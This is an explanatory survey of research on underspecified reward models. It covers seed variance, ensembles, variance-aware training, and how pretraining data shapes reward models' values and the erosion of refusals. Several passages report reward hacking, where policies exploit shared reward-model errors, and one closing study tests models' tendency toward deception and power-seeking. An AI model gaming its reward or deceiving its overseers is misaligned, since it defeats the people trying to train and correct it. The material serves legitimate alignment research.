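A reward model must score responses that nobody compared, and its training data likewise do not determine those scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of underspecification to preference training by measuring how much such scores vary when only the random seed changes. D'Amour and Heller, who had worked on the earlier study of classifiers, also worked on this one, and its design resembles their BERT experiment.

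The researchers pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The pretraining seed determined the initial weights and which text the model read, because no run was long enough to cover the whole collection. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy as a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

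Two of the three tasks use preference pairs, one with summaries of Reddit posts and the other with replies from a chat assistant. For the third, the researchers trained models to judge whether one text follows from another, and used them to score how faithful news summaries are to their articles. Each training example for this task has its own label, so this isn't preference training, but the researchers varied the seeds in the same way.

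On held-out pairs, the largest summary models picked the preferred summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The largest assistant models averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Across all sizes and tasks, the standard deviation was between 0.3 and 1.2 points, so a developer comparing held-out accuracy would have had little reason to choose one of the 25 over another.

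### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

The simplest way to use a reward model involves no further training. In best-of-n sampling, a policy writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Every reward model gets the same candidates, so any difference in the result comes from the scores. With 16 candidates, two reward models picked the same response this often:

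| Task and size | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 45% | 70% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 39% | 65% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 40% | 57% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 41% | 62% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 41% | 58% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 44% | 55% |

Two models from different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. They still agreed much more often than random picks would, which is about 6% of the time. Agreement between models with the same pretraining seed fell as the models grew.

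Many of these disagreements may be between answers of nearly equal quality, so the scores that other reward models give the chosen answer are a better measure of how much the disagreements matter. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model for summaries chose among 64 candidates, its own average score rose by 2.21 compared with taking a single response. The rise was 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining seed and 1.68 when scored by models with other pretraining seeds, which is about 76% of the apparent gain. That share was 80% for the smallest models and 74% for the middle size, again with no sign that scale helps.

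Part of the gain is missing because, with more candidates, an answer that this particular reward model overrates is more likely to win. A second reward model built on the same pretrained copy is a poor check, since it tends to overrate the same answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that earlier work understated reward hacking, in which the policy exploits a reward model's errors, because that work trained a policy with one reward model and checked it with another that had the same pretraining data.

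### From the reward model into the policy

Best-of-n sampling can only choose among responses that the starting policy already writes. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so it can move towards whatever its reward model overrates. On the summary task, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries of each post every 2,000 training steps and ranked them with each reward model. The rank correlation between reward models fell during training, especially under a weak KL penalty. It was also much lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds.

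The exact solution of the training objective shows how a reward model's arbitrary choices affect the policy. Suppose two reward models differ only in how far they score response $a$ above response $b$, and the gap is larger by $\delta$ in the first model. The odds of $a$ against $b$ are then $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as high in the first model's ideal policy as in the second's. If $\delta$ is 0.5, that factor is 1.65 when $\beta=1$ and 148 when $\beta=0.1$. Both models may still have the same held-out accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which response in each test pair scores higher, and $a$ and $b$ may not resemble anything in the test set.

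*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows that the loss from training on a flawed reward instead of a perfect one has the same exponential dependence. It also finds that reinforcement learning in practice gains much less reward than the exact solution would for the same KL divergence. The factor of 148 therefore describes ideal training, and a real policy may reflect less of the difference.

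Eisenstein and colleagues tested the effect on quality by training policies at several strengths of the KL penalty and scoring their outputs with a reward model built on the largest T5. The table below gives the average scores on the assistant task for policies trained with the smallest reward models. The last two columns use the average score of five reward models as the reward.

| KL weight β | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
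|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, each reduction in the penalty made the policy worse, even though the policy was free to earn more of the reward it was trained on. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the decline began at a weaker penalty and was slight. The score for a single model rose to 2.32 at $\beta=0.025$, then fell to 2.25 at 0.01.

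### Combining several scores

The last two columns of the table show the standard remedy, an ensemble, which scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. Eisenstein and colleagues tried four ways of combining them. Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and give another response 1.5 each. The mean (2 against 1.5) and the median (3 against 1.5) favour the first response. The minimum (−2 against 1.5) and the mean minus the standard deviation (0 against 1.5) favour the second, because both lower a response's score when the models disagree. The median and the minimum make sense only if all the models have the same zero point, so the researchers added a small training term to fix the otherwise harmless constant in each model's rewards.

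The rule for combining scores mattered little, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top. It mattered more whether the ensemble members came from different fine-tuning seeds or different pretraining seeds. When the 3-billion-parameter models were used to choose among 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% with five pretraining seeds. In reinforcement learning, an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds was sometimes no better than a single model. On the summary task, with the smallest reward models and the weakest penalty, the median of five fine-tuning seeds led to an average score of −1.94, slightly worse than the −1.78 for a single model. Five pretraining seeds led to −0.87.

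A likely reason is that members fine-tuned from one copy start with the same internal features. They therefore tend to generalize from the comparisons to unseen responses in the same way and make the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove.

The evaluator in these tests was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, which could have made it too lenient. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the largest reward models using PaLM 2, a general language model prompted to choose the better response. Ensembles again beat single models. The advantage of pretraining seeds over fine-tuning seeds in best-of-n sampling was significant for summaries but not for the assistant. PaLM 2's judgments also showed declines during reinforcement learning that the first evaluator's scores did not.

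Few developers will pretrain a model five times to get a better reward. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes an alternative that takes less compute and lists others that have been tried, such as putting several output layers on one network, training a small add-on for each ensemble member, or averaging the members' weights into one model. Ensemble members that share one pretrained network lack the kind of variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

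### Errors that every member shares

Even the ensembles of pretraining seeds produced policies with odd patterns in their output. In the assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies contained a list. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's replies contained one, whether the policy was trained on the ensemble or on any one of three of its five members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. Policies trained for factual consistency instead wrote short summaries with few numbers, which leave less to get wrong. Ensembles helped little on this task.

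These habits seem to have different causes. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries and copying, and training exaggerated those preferences, which is closer to misspecification. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the data gave no obvious reason to favour them. The preference for lists looks more like an inductive bias that produced the same result in most runs. All the T5 copies had the same architecture and were trained on samples of the same text collection, so a common bias would not be surprising.

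Eisenstein and colleagues suggest why the ensemble doesn't flag such replies. The models in an ensemble usually disagree about borderline examples but can agree too readily about examples far from the training data, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards such examples. Coste and colleagues had been more optimistic, reporting the same year that ensembles effectively mitigated the problem in an experiment with synthetic labels.

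Using ensemble members from different model families doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve school mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four evaluators as the reward. One evaluator was the model itself, and the others were frozen models from three other developers. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the evaluators' average verdict kept rising.

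### Why agreement does not show correctness

Suppose five reward models all give 2 points to a reply with a list and 1 point to a reply without a list. The reply with the list may be better by 1 point, or the replies may be equally good and all five models may overrate lists by 1 point. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the cases apart. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove the general result that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as a human check or a known correct answer.

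They also show what averaging does to errors that are only partly shared. If $J$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Adding judges shrinks the first term towards zero, while the second approaches $\sigma^2\rho$. After removing the constants, the average disagreement between judges, measured as the variance of their scores around the mean, is $\sigma^2\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$. For a given $\sigma^2$, this disagreement approaches zero as $\rho$ approaches 1, which is also when averaging the judges helps least.

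If the errors of $J$ judges have correlation $\rho$, together they do as well as $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent judges. In an audit with reward models from three families, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges did as well as about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never do better than about 1.8 independent ones. The estimate is rough because the audit measured errors against another reward model. Independent noise in that model looks like an error common to all the judges and makes the 1.5 too low, while any mistakes it shares with them make the figure too high.

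More encouragingly, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if a policy is trained optimally on the average of $n$ reward models, its true reward approaches the ideal at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof assumes that the reward models' errors average to zero over training runs. A hundred runs would then reduce the random error in the scores to about a tenth, but they would not reduce a bias toward lists if most runs acquire it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

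Averaging still helps somewhat in practice. In a second test, Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. With five judges' scores averaged, the chosen answer was correct for 10.0% of the problems, compared with about 7.2% for individual judges. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have reached 36.7%. More elaborate ways of weighting the judges did no better than the plain average. Only about 3% of the model's answers were correct, so this is a hard and rather narrow test.

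### Ten identically trained reward models

More recent work uses disagreement differently, to measure how far to trust each score. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same roughly 50,000 preference pairs with the same settings. They partly trained one reward model based on Google's Gemma 2B, froze the network, and trained ten output layers on top of it, each with 2,048 weights. The ten models therefore use the same features and differ only in their output layers. They trained these layers for only half a pass over the data, so some of the disagreement may come from the random starting weights.

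The ten models gave different scores to the same answer, for instance a correct reply to a question about who created Superman. A companion paper, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024), reports average variances of 4.2 to 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 20, depending on the type of prompt. Part of this variance is only the harmless constant, so the preferred response's lead over the rejected one is more informative. The variance of that lead averaged 2.37 for ordinary chat, 1.56 for safety, 0.80 for difficult chat and 0.09 for reasoning. The medians were lower (1.38 for ordinary chat and 0.01 for reasoning), so a minority of prompts accounted for much of the disagreement.

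Their method, variance-aware policy optimization, makes the KL penalty depend on this disagreement. Ordinary training in their set-up uses the usual objective with $\beta=1$. The new method replaces that fixed weight with a separate one for each response, and maximizes the average of

$$r(x,y)-\sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the average of the ten scores and $\sigma^2(x,y)$ is their variance. Making a response more probable now costs more if the ten scores for it differ widely.

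In a small example, two prompts have two responses each, and the better response's true reward is 1 point higher for both prompts. The estimate of this lead has random error with a standard deviation of 1 for the first prompt and 10 for the second. If the policy shifts probability in proportion to the estimated leads, it ends up worse than it started 42% of the time, mostly because of the error on the second prompt. If it first divides each estimated lead by the variance of its error, that chance falls to 16%.

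Banerjee and colleagues prove a general version. They assume each score is the true reward plus normally distributed error with mean zero, and replace the KL penalty with a limit on a weighted squared distance from the reference policy. Weighting by the variance then never raises the probability that the new policy has a lower true reward than the reference. Their first proof doesn't require the new policy's probabilities to sum to one. The companion paper adds this requirement, allows errors on different responses to be correlated, and proves that for small updates no other weighting of this kind has a lower risk.

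To test the method, they trained 80 policies with it and 80 with ordinary training in each of seven settings. Only one setting used the ten output layers. Its policy was GPT-2, which is old and small, and a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the measure of true reward. In that setting, 29% of the policies from ordinary training ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 5% from the new method. The average reward hardly changed (0.31 with ordinary training and 0.34 with the new method), but the variance between policies fell by a factor of six.

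In the other six settings, a language model gave each text a range of scores for aesthetic value on a scale from 1 to 100, and training used a random score from that range. The share of policies worse than the starting model fell from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 29% to 24% in the weakest. However, the true reward was the midpoint of the same range, so the errors averaged zero by construction. The policies also improved very little. If their results are roughly normally distributed, the reported averages and risks imply gains of about 0.2 points or less over the starting model.

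It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from varying the penalty, since the method usually strengthens it as well. A range 12 points wide has a variance of 12, which makes the penalty twelve times as strong as in ordinary training. A comparison with a uniformly stronger penalty would separate the two effects.

The more basic problem is that the method relaxes the penalty where the scores agree. If two responses each have a variance of 0.1 and all members overestimate one of them by 0.5, its odds against the other are multiplied by up to 148, as they were with $\beta=0.1$. A habit that all members reward, such as writing lists, could therefore spread faster than under ordinary training. Variance-aware training should protect against chance errors from a single training run, but errors common to all runs need another safeguard.

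### Measurements on newer reward models

Current reward models are larger than the T5 models and learn from more data, but seeds still affect them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained one reward model with five seeds and reports the scores on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. On most of its questions, the model must pick the one correct response out of four. The overall score varied by about 0.011 out of 1. The score on one part of the benchmark, which depends on subtle differences between responses, varied by 0.072. The seeds changed only the reward-model training, so these figures don't include differences from pretraining.

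Benchmark scores do predict how well reward models perform in some uses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and the results correlated at 0.87 with the models' benchmark scores. The scores predicted reinforcement learning results much less well. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally capable policies, and some high-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different line of models than the policy.

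Malik and colleagues' finding that many reward models led to equally capable policies is compatible with Eisenstein and colleagues' results. Malik and colleagues measured average performance on nine tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and two policies can do equally well on those while their responses differ in length, format or tone. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports a case where quality differed as well. Three reward models trained by different methods did about equally well in best-of-n sampling, but when each supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, two of the three policies soon deteriorated.

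Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) also looked for disagreements directly in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They collected five responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with ten public reward models. For each pair of reward models, they kept the ten comparisons on which the two differed most and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which response was better. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score in Malik and colleagues' table of leading models, but it came last here, matching Claude's choice on 24.9% of its comparisons. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored about eight points lower on the benchmark but came first, with 91.6%.

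The ten rates average almost exactly 50%, as expected if the two reward models in each comparison usually favour opposite responses and the judge can match only one. So a rate of 24.9% means that the judge sided against the model in most of its sharpest disagreements, not that the model is wrong about three quarters of ordinary pairs. The judge is a single language model and may share errors with some of the reward models. Because the ten reward models differ in size, training data and base model, we can't tell from the ranking which of these differences caused the disagreements.

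## What the starting model was pretrained on

To find out how much the base model contributes to disagreements between reward models, researchers have to keep the preference data and settings fixed and change only the base model. Christian and colleagues did this to follow up on the two reward models that scored "love" and "freedom" highest.

### Agency and communion

Their method builds on the search behind that example, which scores every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This ranks all one-token answers without sampling. They then find where the words on the psychologists' lists rank. The lists contain words of agency, which concern individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and words of communion, which concern relationships with others (love, family, friendship).

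They compared ten public reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Llama 3 models with 3 or 8 billion parameters and four on Gemma 2 models with 2 or 27 billion. Here they scored only the nouns on the lists, as answers to 54 versions of the question, because a full search needs a separate pass through the model for each token. The Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher and words of communion lower than the Gemma-based models did.

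Half of the questions asked for the worst thing instead of the best, and on those the difference reversed. This is evidence that the models weren't simply giving certain words high scores whatever the question. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, which leaves plenty of overlap. Llama-based models don't favour agency over communion outright. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

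A second set of word lists, covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may have little to do with what a model scores as good.

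Single words are weak evidence about full replies, but Malik and colleagues found that the base model influenced how reward models ranked full replies too. Reward models ranked responses written by their own base model, or a close relative of it, higher than other reward models did. The effect was slight, and it remained after they separated the reward models by preference dataset. The preference data also had an effect. Reward models trained on data from Tulu, an open model family, favoured Tulu's responses more.

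### Tracing the difference to pretraining

A reward model starts with the internal features of the language model it is built on, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same difference in the language models. They ranked 82 nouns, each a single token in both vocabularies, by the probability that each model gave them as an answer. The instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split between agency and communion, including the reversal for the worst thing, and so did the pretrained versions.

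They also compared the language models over the whole vocabulary, with the same implied reward that DPO uses. If Gemma gives a token probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is proportional to $\log(q/p)$, apart from the usual constant. The raw ratio has a practical flaw, which is that it can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore weight it by the average probability:

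$$\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

Suppose one token rises from a probability of $10^{-12}$ in Gemma to $10^{-8}$ in Llama, and another rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The raw log-ratios are 9.2 and 1.6, so the first token, which is junk, ranks higher. After weighting, they are about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ and 0.48, so the second ranks higher. As a test, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with any of ten words about authority, and the weighted score picked out those ten words.

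For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring token in the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B. "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size.

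So the difference existed before preference training began, and it isn't limited to two small models. But the comparison doesn't show which property of pretraining produced it, because Gemma and Llama differ in architecture, vocabulary and training recipe as well as in the text they were trained on.

### Retraining with identical data

To see how much of the difference survives preference training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same loss, settings and data for both. They used Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a larger dataset, Unified Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and ran the full token search on the saved copies.

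With the Skywork data, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies as the models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "marriages" and "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. The remaining gap stayed about the same for the last two thirds of training, so more steps on the same pairs would probably have changed little.

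More pairs reduced the difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models, but Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 or more. The choice between the two datasets mattered little. The estimate doesn't carry over to other starting models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Training on the Skywork data did not reduce its distance from the other two and may have increased it, and it still differed from both after 106,000 pairs.

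The two public reward models that scored "love" and "freedom" highest were trained on far more data, first 632,000 comparisons and then Skywork, yet a large gap remained. Their developer also used a regularizer, an extra training term meant to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may well preserve its other tendencies too. We can't tell whether the gap remained because of the regularizer or because that much data is not enough to close it. That would require two models trained on the same 632,000 comparisons without the regularizer.

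The retraining results come from one question and apparently one run per combination of model and dataset, so the broad trend from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs is more convincing than any exact threshold.

### Two routes into the policy

In reinforcement learning, the base model can influence the result through both the reference policy and the reward model. Suppose the reference policy makes "freedom" three times as probable as "love", and a reward model built on the same base scores "freedom" 0.5 higher. With $\beta=0.5$, the exact solution multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5/0.5}\approx2.7$, so "freedom" becomes about eight times as probable. Removing the bias from the reward model would still leave the 3-to-1 odds. Conversely, Christian and colleagues point out that correcting the effect of the KL penalty deals with only half of the problem.

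In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tracked policies, rather than reward models, through preference training. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of two preference datasets, using both DPO and the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, for eight combinations in total. In the test, the policy reads about someone who must tell a friend what they thought of, say, a cake, and chooses one of eight phrases. The researchers used a model that psychologists developed for human politeness to infer from these choices how much weight the speaker puts on being informative, being kind, and appearing to be either.

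The Qwen-based policies put more weight on being informative than the Llama-based ones, with either dataset and either method. Training on UltraFeedback, whose labels reward truthfulness and following instructions, led to more weight on being informative than training on Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. It shifted both families in the same direction without making them converge. PPO, however, brought the balance between informativeness and kindness that the speaker wants to project to about the same value in all four combinations of model family and dataset. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, much as in the reward models.

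Training made only one pass over the data, so the results may understate the effect preference data can have. Still, they make it less likely that the differences between reward models are an artefact of one-word answers.

### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* uses a similar design to study human-like cognitive biases in models after supervised fine-tuning. It starts with two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B. Their developers had fine-tuned OLMo on the Tulu-2 instruction dataset and T5 on Flan. The study fine-tunes each model on both datasets, with three seeds for each combination. Models fine-tuned on the same dataset should show similar biases if the instruction data causes them, while models that share a starting model should do so if pretraining is the cause.

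The study measures 32 biases by comparing the model's answers to two versions of a question. To test anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen, it asks the model how much of a budget to allocate. One version first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. A score near zero means the added text made no consistent difference, and a positive score means it shifted the answer as it would for people.

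Models with the same starting point had more similar profiles across the 32 scores. When the study grouped models by starting model, the average distance between groups was 12% larger than the average distance within them, compared with 4% when it grouped them by instruction data. A standard measure of how well groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.10 for starting models and 0.03 for instruction data. Pretraining therefore explains more of the pattern than instruction data does, but both values are low, so much of the variation remains unexplained. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned on shared datasets also grouped by starting model.

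One bias shows how the starting model can matter even when it doesn't display the behaviour itself. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it is logically valid. On valid arguments, neither pretrained model showed much of it, with scores of 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After fine-tuning, the averages over three seeds were:

| Starting model | Trained on Tulu-2 | Trained on Flan |
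|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The same data moved the two models in opposite directions, so measuring the bias before fine-tuning would not have predicted the outcome. Status-quo bias was less consistent. OLMo's score for it after training on Tulu-2 was −0.53, −0.44 or 0.27, depending on the seed.

OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so "pretraining" here covers every difference between them. Isolating the effect of the text requires starting from a single model and varying only the text it is trained on.

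### Six branches from one model

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, did this for the last part of pretraining. They took a version of OLMo 2 1B that had read about 49 billion tokens and trained six copies on 500 million more, about 1% of what it had already read. Each copy, or branch, read a different kind of text in this final window:

- educational web pages
- web pages selected with a different filter
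- discussions of norms, including how AI models should behave
- safety text, with harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

All six models then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, which included refusals of harmful requests, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The researchers repeated both stages with three seeds.

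After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%, averaged over three test sets. The two also scored within about a point of each other on instruction following and general ability, though the match on general ability is less informative than it sounds because the models were at an early stage and their MMLU scores were close to chance. A developer would have had no reason to expect the two branches to respond differently to DPO.

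Lu and colleagues measure the response by refusal erosion, the share of refusals that later training removes. If $R_b$ is the percentage of requests in test set $b$ that a model refuses, the erosion for branch $c$ is

$$E_b(c)=R_b(c\text{ after SFT})-R_b(c\text{ after DPO})$$

A branch can end with a higher refusal rate because it started higher or because it lost less, so the table gives the drop in percentage points. It also includes a model that went straight to SFT without a final window.

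| Test set | No extra window | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

DPO thus lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web branch, to about 57%, and by 24.0 points in the safety branch, to about 64%. UltraFeedback's labels concern helpfulness, and the drop in refusals was a side effect.

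The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" near the beginning, which could misclassify some responses. To check this method, they also used WildGuard, a trained classifier. It gave the same label for 97 to 99% of responses, and the gap between the branches was similar. They also removed test questions that overlapped with the safety text.

Among the other branches, the second kind of web text and the mathematical text gave no more protection than the first kind of web text. The discussions of norms gave almost no extra protection overall, even though they contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, so the safety branch had probably learned more than stock phrases. The result for the synthetic educational text is harder to explain. It protected refusals on two of the three test sets, and after DPO that branch's overall refusal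 rate was statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch's.

### How equal models can diverge

The exact solution of the training objective depends on only one property of the starting model, the probabilities it assigns to responses. If two SFT models assigned every response the same probability, training both on the same data would produce the same policy, provided it reached the exact solution. So either the branches already differed in ways the tests missed, or the actual training didn't reach the exact solution.

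Both are plausible. The tests took the most probable token at each step, which hides how close the decision was. Suppose one model refuses a request with probability 55% and another with probability 95%, and both otherwise comply. The tests count both as refusing. If DPO divides the odds of refusal by $e$, the probabilities fall to 31% and 87%, and only the second model still counts as refusing. The branches' weights may also have been organized differently, so that making a helpful answer more probable affected refusals more in one branch than in the other.

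Lu and colleagues did not find the mechanism, but they ruled out the simplest explanation, that DPO barely changed the safety branch. In a check with one seed, the weights of both branches changed by the same relative amount, about 0.17%. The branches were also about equally accurate on held-out preference pairs, at 49% and 50%, which is no better than guessing.

### Order, method and dose

DPO removed less refusal when the safety text came last in pretraining. Lu and colleagues trained two further branches on the same filtered web text and the same safety text, in opposite orders. DPO removed an average of 20.9 points of refusal from the branch with safety text last, compared with 35.9 points from the branch with safety text first. Total exposure can't explain the difference, because both branches were trained on the same material.

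The result also held for reinforcement learning. The researchers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. They trained the models on two arithmetic tasks whose rewards had nothing to do with harmful requests. The first rewarded correctly finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The web and safety branches reached similar accuracy on it, 59.4% and 58.7%, but the web branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety branch's by 6.1. After training on the second task, refusal rates fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points.

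With a different model family, Pythia 1B, DPO removed 25.3 points from the web branch and 10.5 from the safety branch, although the safety branch started almost five points lower. The web branch also lost more when human votes from the Chatbot Arena website replaced UltraFeedback. Those losses were smaller, at 9.1 and 6.8 points, but this dataset had about a third as many pairs.

The effect weakened as the window became small relative to earlier training. When the researchers added the same 500 million tokens at different points in OLMo's pretraining, the safety text reduced erosion, compared with web text, by these amounts:

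| Tokens read before the window | Window as a share of these | Points of refusal protected |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 |

The middle value had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so it could easily be zero. At the 49-billion-token point, a smaller window of 50 million tokens, about 0.1% of the training so far, had a clear effect, while one of 5 million had almost none. If the effect depends on the window's relative size, a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens would need a window of about 40 billion to match the original experiment.

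Keeping its refusals did not clearly make the safety branch safer. WildGuard scores showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' outputs were. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, except on Pythia, where both branches refused them equally often. Lu and colleagues tested how readily the branches agreed with users, but the ranking depended on the scoring method. Tests of persona and values showed no consistent pattern. The experiment therefore supports a claim about refusals in small models, but it is too early to extend that claim to values in general.

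*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) provides some related evidence from a larger model, Qwen3 32B. Other researchers had trained versions of this model to behave less selfishly in simulated emergencies. Further fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data could erase that behaviour while leaving general ability intact. The behaviour survived better if the model had first had midtraining, which is extra training on documents between pretraining and SFT.

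### Whether enough data overrides the start

A reasonable reply to these studies is that the starting model matters only because developers use too little preference data. The narrowing gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models supports this, and Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) support it more strongly in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews to voyages. One set of midtraining documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another described dispatchers who maximize profit. The researchers trained copies of the 110-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of such documents, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit would lead to the same choice of crew.

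These examples did not show the dispatcher's motive, and midtraining determined which motive the model followed. When the charter and profit later favoured different crews, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit-trained model chose profit 92% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose profit 46% of the time.

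These were demonstrations, not preference pairs, and most settings had only one seed. But the result suggests that the number of examples matters less than their relevance, since all 164 replacements showed which motive should take priority. General preference data probably contains few comparisons between freedom and love, which may be why it took about 100,000 pairs to bring two reward models close together on that question. One could test this by adding a few hundred such comparisons to the Skywork data and measuring how quickly the gap between the models closes.

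However, developers can only add comparisons for questions they have thought of. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how the pretraining text described AI. In one version, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. All the models then received the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on 270,000 preference pairs. After this training, the models were tested on questions that offered an AI assistant a choice between a good and a bad action. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained without the synthetic documents chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with them.

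That is a large difference to remain after training on 270,000 pairs, 26,000 of which concerned safety. But Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples mostly dealt with users' misuse of the model, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test dealt with deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The added documents described situations like those in the test questions, although before SFT the benefit also extended to questions for which the researchers had generated no documents. Some of the difference could also be chance, since there was only one pretraining run for each kind of text.

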